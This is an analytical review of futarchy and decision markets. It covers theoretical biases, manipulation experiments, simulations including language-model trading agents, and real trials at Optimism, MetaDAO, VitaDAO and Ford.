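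Hanson would add an option to wait when the timing of a decision is uncertain. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the truth about a policy comes out before the decision, and that the policy is adopted whenever there is no news. It is then adopted in 70 per cent of cases: 40 per cent with no news, where it is worth 70 on average, and 30 per cent with good news, where it is worth 100. The price of bets on adoption is therefore about 83, which is above the status quo's 80, so a policy worth 70 on average would be adopted if the decision came early. With separate markets for deciding now and for waiting, adopting now is worth 70 and rejecting for good is worth 80. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86, where 90 is the average result if the truth comes out first, so prices would favour waiting.

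*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these remedies fail because traders can create the bias among themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, which would slightly reduce welfare. If traders believe that a market would approve such a waste only in good times, approval becomes a sign of prosperity, and this raises the value of contracts on welfare if the bull is built. Nobody can profit by betting against this belief, because the belief helps make itself true.

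This argument seems strongest when traders are unsure how the market will close. If everyone can see that the bull is about to win, they learn little new about the economy from its approval. A commenter on Dynomight's post made a related point using a cancer treatment that is very unlikely to be right, such as amputating a leg. Speculators can buy contracts on it while it has little chance of being chosen, because they expect a refund. Once it looks likely to win, they risk a loss and have reason to sell. Prices for unlikely options may therefore be meaningless even when the market picks a sensible winner, though Dynomight's coins show that the market won't always pick one.

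### Drawing lots

Refunds can also reward manipulation. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that a fully informed trader who doesn't care about the decision may profit by causing a worse option to win. In an invented example, option A is worth 75 and trades at 70, while option B is worth 65 and trades at 40. An honest trader can earn up to 5 per contract by buying A. But if nobody can trade afterwards, a dishonest trader can sell A until its price falls to 60 and buy B until its price reaches 65. B wins, the sales of A are refunded, and the trader makes up to 25 on each contract in B.

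The standard remedy is to choose partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes rules that give every option some chance of being chosen but strongly favour the one with the best forecast. The rules also scale up gains and losses on less likely options. If an option has a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, they are multiplied by 20, so a trader expects to earn the same from a forecast as in an ordinary market. Honest forecasts then pay best, at least for traders who ignore how their trades affect later trades. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores a way to avoid the random draw.

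A little randomness is not enough without such scaling. Suppose a coin toss settles 5 per cent of decisions in the policy example and the officials settle the rest. If bets pay out whether the coin or the officials decide, the adoption price falls only from 100 to 98.5. In general the price is 100 − 30*ε*, where *ε* is the share of decisions settled by coin toss, so more than two thirds of decisions would have to be random to bring it below 80.

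If bets pay out only after a coin toss, the price is exactly 70. But manipulating the price becomes cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of two firms competing for a government contract. A coin toss settles 1 per cent of such decisions, and in the rest, officials pick the firm with the higher price 80 per cent of the time. The worse firm can raise its price by buying bets on itself, and it loses that money only if a coin toss picks it, which happens once in 200 decisions. It could stake about 158 times the value of the government contract and still expect to break even.

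Multiplying payouts by 200 would make the firm's expected loss realistic again. However, an honest trader would then need £200 as security for a £1 bet, which would drive away many people with useful knowledge. Voters may also dislike the lottery. It would do very little harm on average, but occasionally a government would have to adopt a policy that it expected to be harmful. That might be acceptable when designing a tax form, but it clearly isn't when deciding whether to go to war.

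### A rich trader in a simulated market

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent-based model to test how far one rich trader can move a price. A hundred bettors trade contracts on an election while public opinion drifts at random. Each bettor receives a noisy signal of that opinion, updates a private estimate, and buys or sells accordingly. Smart and colleagues then added a "whale", a trader with a large share of all the money and a fixed, mistaken valuation.

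Let *η* be the true value, *m* the price, *W* the whale's valuation and *ρ* its share of the money. When buying and selling balance,

(1 − *ρ*)(*η* − *m*) + *ρ*(*W* − *m*) = 0,

which gives a price error of

*m* − *η* = *ρ*(*W* − *η*).

In the simulations, the whale needed about 40 per cent of the money to cause what Smart and colleagues consider a meaningful error. But their whale valued the contract only 10 cents too high, so by the formula 40 per cent of the money moves the price by just 4 cents. A manipulator who doesn't mind losing money can act on a far more extreme valuation, and so could cause the same error with a smaller share of the money.

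Futarchy also gives a manipulator two prices to distort. Suppose a policy is worth 70 and the status quo 80. A manipulator who trades as if the policy were worth 100 and the status quo 0 would, by the same formula, move the prices to 70 + 30*ρ* and 80 − 80*ρ*. These cross when *ρ* is one eleventh, so about 9 per cent of the money in each market could get the policy adopted. The manipulator would then receive a refund for every trade in the status quo market. Smart and colleagues derived the formula as an approximation for a single market, so the 9 per cent is only a rough indication, but it suggests that results for election betting may make futarchy look safer than it is.

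How long an error lasts depends on the other bettors. Those who change their estimates slowly prolong it. When a whale with 30 per cent of the money distorted the price, moderate herding, in which bettors partly copy the market price, hardly slowed the recovery. When bettors relied entirely on the price, it oscillated and took longer to recover. Well-informed bettors made money from the whale's mistakes, which should eventually use up its funds. But an error that lasts an hour can still mislead a government that acts on the price at a set time. Averaging prices over several days would make such an attack more expensive.

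### AI traders that make the same mistakes

The bettors in this model receive independent signals, so their errors tend to cancel out. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for language models. Agents started with $100 each and traded on 50 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Among ten agents running on the same small Llama model, errors had an average correlation of 0.70. By the formula that reduced the Kenyan trial's 8,812 pupils to about 545, these agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, adding agents can never raise this number above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Markets with forty agents were no more accurate than markets with five. The ten-agent market answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, and a single agent without a market answered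 70.2 per cent correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models from different companies lowered it to 0.40, at which ten agents are about as informative as 2.2 independent forecasters. The models were small by current standards, and the questions concerned popular misconceptions, on which models trained on similar text may be especially likely to make the same mistakes.

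Different models can share errors on other tasks too. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models judge how real betting questions had turned out, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77 per cent of the time. In a futarchy run by AI agents, shared errors could therefore affect the agencies that measure welfare as well as the traders.

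The same study by Begin and colleagues includes a rare comparison between a market and another mechanism, open debate. With nine honest agents and one instructed to mislead, accuracy was 74 per cent in the debate and 67.6 per cent in the market. With one honest agent and nine misleading ones, it fell to 44 per cent in the debate but only to 59.6 per cent in the market. Misleading agents can make bad arguments for free, but they need money to move a price far.

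### Has anyone run the full test?

Nobody appears to have published the test called for in the original proposal, which was to have futarchy govern a simulated world and compare the results with those of other systems. The existing simulations include betting markets but no government, so their traders don't live under the policies the market selects or vote on what counts as welfare.

The nearest thing to a world run by futarchy may be a game of rock-paper-scissors on Manifold. In each round, a player, Tumbles, secretly chose a move, and users traded three contracts, one for each move Manifold could play. Manifold played the move with the highest price, and that contract paid out if Manifold won the best-of-seven match. Tumbles could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of a round. Manifold won 4–3. The match shows that the rule can operate, but it is almost no evidence of the rule's quality,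 because choosing moves at random would have won the match half the time.

Rehm's fishery could be adapted for a better test, because its AI agents already write laws that a program enforces. A researcher could let the agents vote on a measure of welfare, such as the number still fed after twelve rounds, and replace the vote on each law with two conditional markets. The results could then be compared with runs that use the same random seeds under majority voting, a dictator and no laws. The traders would need different information or different models, since trading among ten copies of one model with the same information would add little information to prices.

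### Manipulation in the laboratory

In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an influential experiment on market manipulation, in which volunteers traded an asset worth one of three amounts. Half knew one of the two wrong amounts and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the asset's value. In some sessions, certain traders earned extra money if the typical price was high. These traders tried to push the price up, but the others knew the direction of the manipulation and allowed for it, and prices stayed about as accurate as in the other sessions.

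Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, give a theoretical reason why manipulation might help. A manipulator loses money to anyone who knows the true value, which gives other traders more reason to learn it. In their model, this can make prices more accurate on average when traders are unsure which price the manipulator wants. The argument holds only if traders have enough money and time to respond.

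Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, tested what happens when the odds favour the manipulator. Eight traders dealt in an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each received a private signal that was right two thirds of the time. If *n* of the eight signals point to 100, the best estimate of the asset's value is

100 · 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 2⁸⁻ⁿ),

which is 94 for six such signals and 20 for three. Other volunteers, the forecasters, watched the market and invested according to what they thought the asset was worth.

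In most rounds of the manipulation session, one extra participant knew the true value and held a third of the money. This person was paid only for the forecasters' mistakes, not for trading profits, like a terrorist willing to lose a bet to hide a target. The correlation between average prices and the best estimates was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, and 0.02 in the session with them. Outstanding offers to buy and sell still contained useful information, but completed trades did not. There was only one session of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall is very large.

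The two experiments are compatible, because manipulation is much harder for people who have to pay for it. Under futarchy, though, a company that stands to gain a billion from a policy could treat large trading losses as a business expense.

These experiments used ordinary prediction markets. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel studied markets that determine a decision, which is closer to futarchy. Participants manipulated prices only when they traded alone, could move the price far enough, and knew that the decision would certainly or very probably follow the price. Adding a second trader made manipulation risky, and participants stopped doing it. This result is reassuring for busy markets, but less so for a committee that opens a market on every minor proposal, because many of those markets may attract only one interested trader.

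Even an unmanipulated market can fail to improve decisions if the people using it don't trust its prices. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), participants acting as managers could use market prices to choose a policy. When they merely suspected manipulation, they made too little use of accurate prices and chose worse policies. A strict futarchy avoids this problem because the market price determines the policy, but legislators who suspect manipulation may refuse to accept that rule.

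### Optimism's grants contest

The most informative real trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, a cryptocurrency network whose token holders help govern it. As Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes, betting markets and the network's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same 22. Each chosen project received one grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The grants were meant to increase total value locked (TVL), the value of assets that users deposit in a project, on a group of linked networks over 84 days.

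| Markets' choices | Forecast increase in TVL | Council's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2nd |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3rd |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6th |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside the top ten |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside the top ten |

In total, the markets' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The markets picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer among all those either side selected.

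The forecasts were poor. They predicted total growth of about $239 million for the five winners, while a commenter put the actual growth at about $31 million. Traders used play money, so they lost no real money by exaggerating, and the projects had a reason to exaggerate their prospects to win a grant. The starting prices may also have been too high. Forecasts that exaggerate every project's growth by the same proportion can still identify the best projects, but Rocket Pool, the favourite, ended with no measured TVL. People had apparently confused two ways of counting its deposits.

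A council member objected that the council had received little more than a list of names, whereas it normally studies detailed applications. The member suggested a random selection as a fairer comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. Either way, each method made only three choices that the other did not, which is too few to tell which method is better.

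The contest also differed slightly from what futarchy needs, because it ranked projects by their forecast growth rather than by the difference between their growth with and without a grant. A project that would gain $47 million anyway would therefore rank above one that would gain $10 million with a grant and nothing without one. Two markets per project would have addressed this, but traders would then have had to split their attention between 44 markets.

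Attracting real traders was also a problem. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots and kept 430 forecasters, nearly 89 per cent of whom were new to its governance. Real money would discourage fake accounts and careless forecasts but would also give wealthy participants more influence.

### MetaDAO, VitaDAO and Ford

MetaDAO is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members hold tokens and whose software carries out many of their decisions. It has governed itself by futarchy since late 2023, using the price of its own token as the measure of welfare. For each proposal, the token trades in two markets, one on the condition that the proposal passes and the other on the condition that it fails. The proposal passes if the average price over a few days is sufficiently higher in the first market.

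MetaDAO has gone further than anyone else in using markets to make binding decisions with real money. Its record shows that an organisation can operate this way for years. We can't tell whether its decisions were better than those a vote would have produced, because no similar organisation faced the same proposals under another rule. MetaDAO also avoids the hardest part of Hanson's scheme, getting people with different values to agree on a measure, by using the token price as the goal.

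That choice of goal makes extortion possible. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value. For example, someone with many tokens could propose a payment to themselves that reduces the token's value from $10 to $9, and threaten to sell everything if the proposal fails. If traders expect the sale to push the price down to $8, the proposal passes. Human reviewers can screen out such proposals, but they then hold power that the market was supposed to exercise. In *futarchy today* (2024), Butter, the company that ran Optimism's markets, prefers measures such as TVL to token prices, partly because token prices reflect many things besides a decision's effects.

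VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, has not used futarchy for its decisions. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) examines whether futarchy would have decided its past proposals the same way. It finds complete agreement, but this is very weak evidence because no one traded. Instead, the researchers, who belong to the same community, estimated the value of passing and of failing each proposal after they knew what had happened. For a proposal that passed, they compared the observed result with a cautious guess that little would otherwise have changed, so passing would usually look better if the project had achieved anything. The researchers call the exercise an exploratory heuristic and do not present it as a test of market-based decisions.

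Their survey of 13 such organisations is more useful, because it found very low participation. One proposal at AthenaDAO attracted six votes from about 470 token holders. If equally few people traded in its markets, one trader could easily dominate them, and Teschner and colleagues observed manipulation in that situation.

An older case may show the conditional-price problem. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets on whether new car features would interest customers, conditional on Ford testing them in market research. Low and middling prices greatly overestimated customers' interest. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders took a test as a sign that managers saw some promise in the feature. But Ford may also have refunded bets on features it never showed to customers. Traders who expected refunds had little reason to push a bad feature's price down, so the data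 can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Which tests could have found which problems

| Problem | What revealed it | Why other tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A price reflects why a policy was chosen as well as what it does | Theory, then Manifold's coin market | The simulated elections and most manipulation experiments involve no decision and no refunds |
| AI traders share errors | Simulated markets of language models | The models of human traders, and the laboratory sessions, use signals with independent errors |
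| Suspicion makes people ignore good prices | Laboratory | Programmed agents use prices in whatever way the modeller specifies |
| Bots sign up, and traders misread the measure | Optimism's contest | Experimenters choose their participants and define each payout exactly |

A laboratory could cheaply test Hanson's remedies for decision selection bias. Students would trade contracts on a status quo worth 80 points and a policy equally likely to be worth 100 or 40. The experimenter would vary whether insiders may trade, whether everyone knows the closing time and whether waiting is one of the options. Because the experimenter sets the values, we would know that a group that adopts the policy without information about its value loses 10 points on average. At Optimism, by contrast, nobody could know what a rejected project would have done with its grant.
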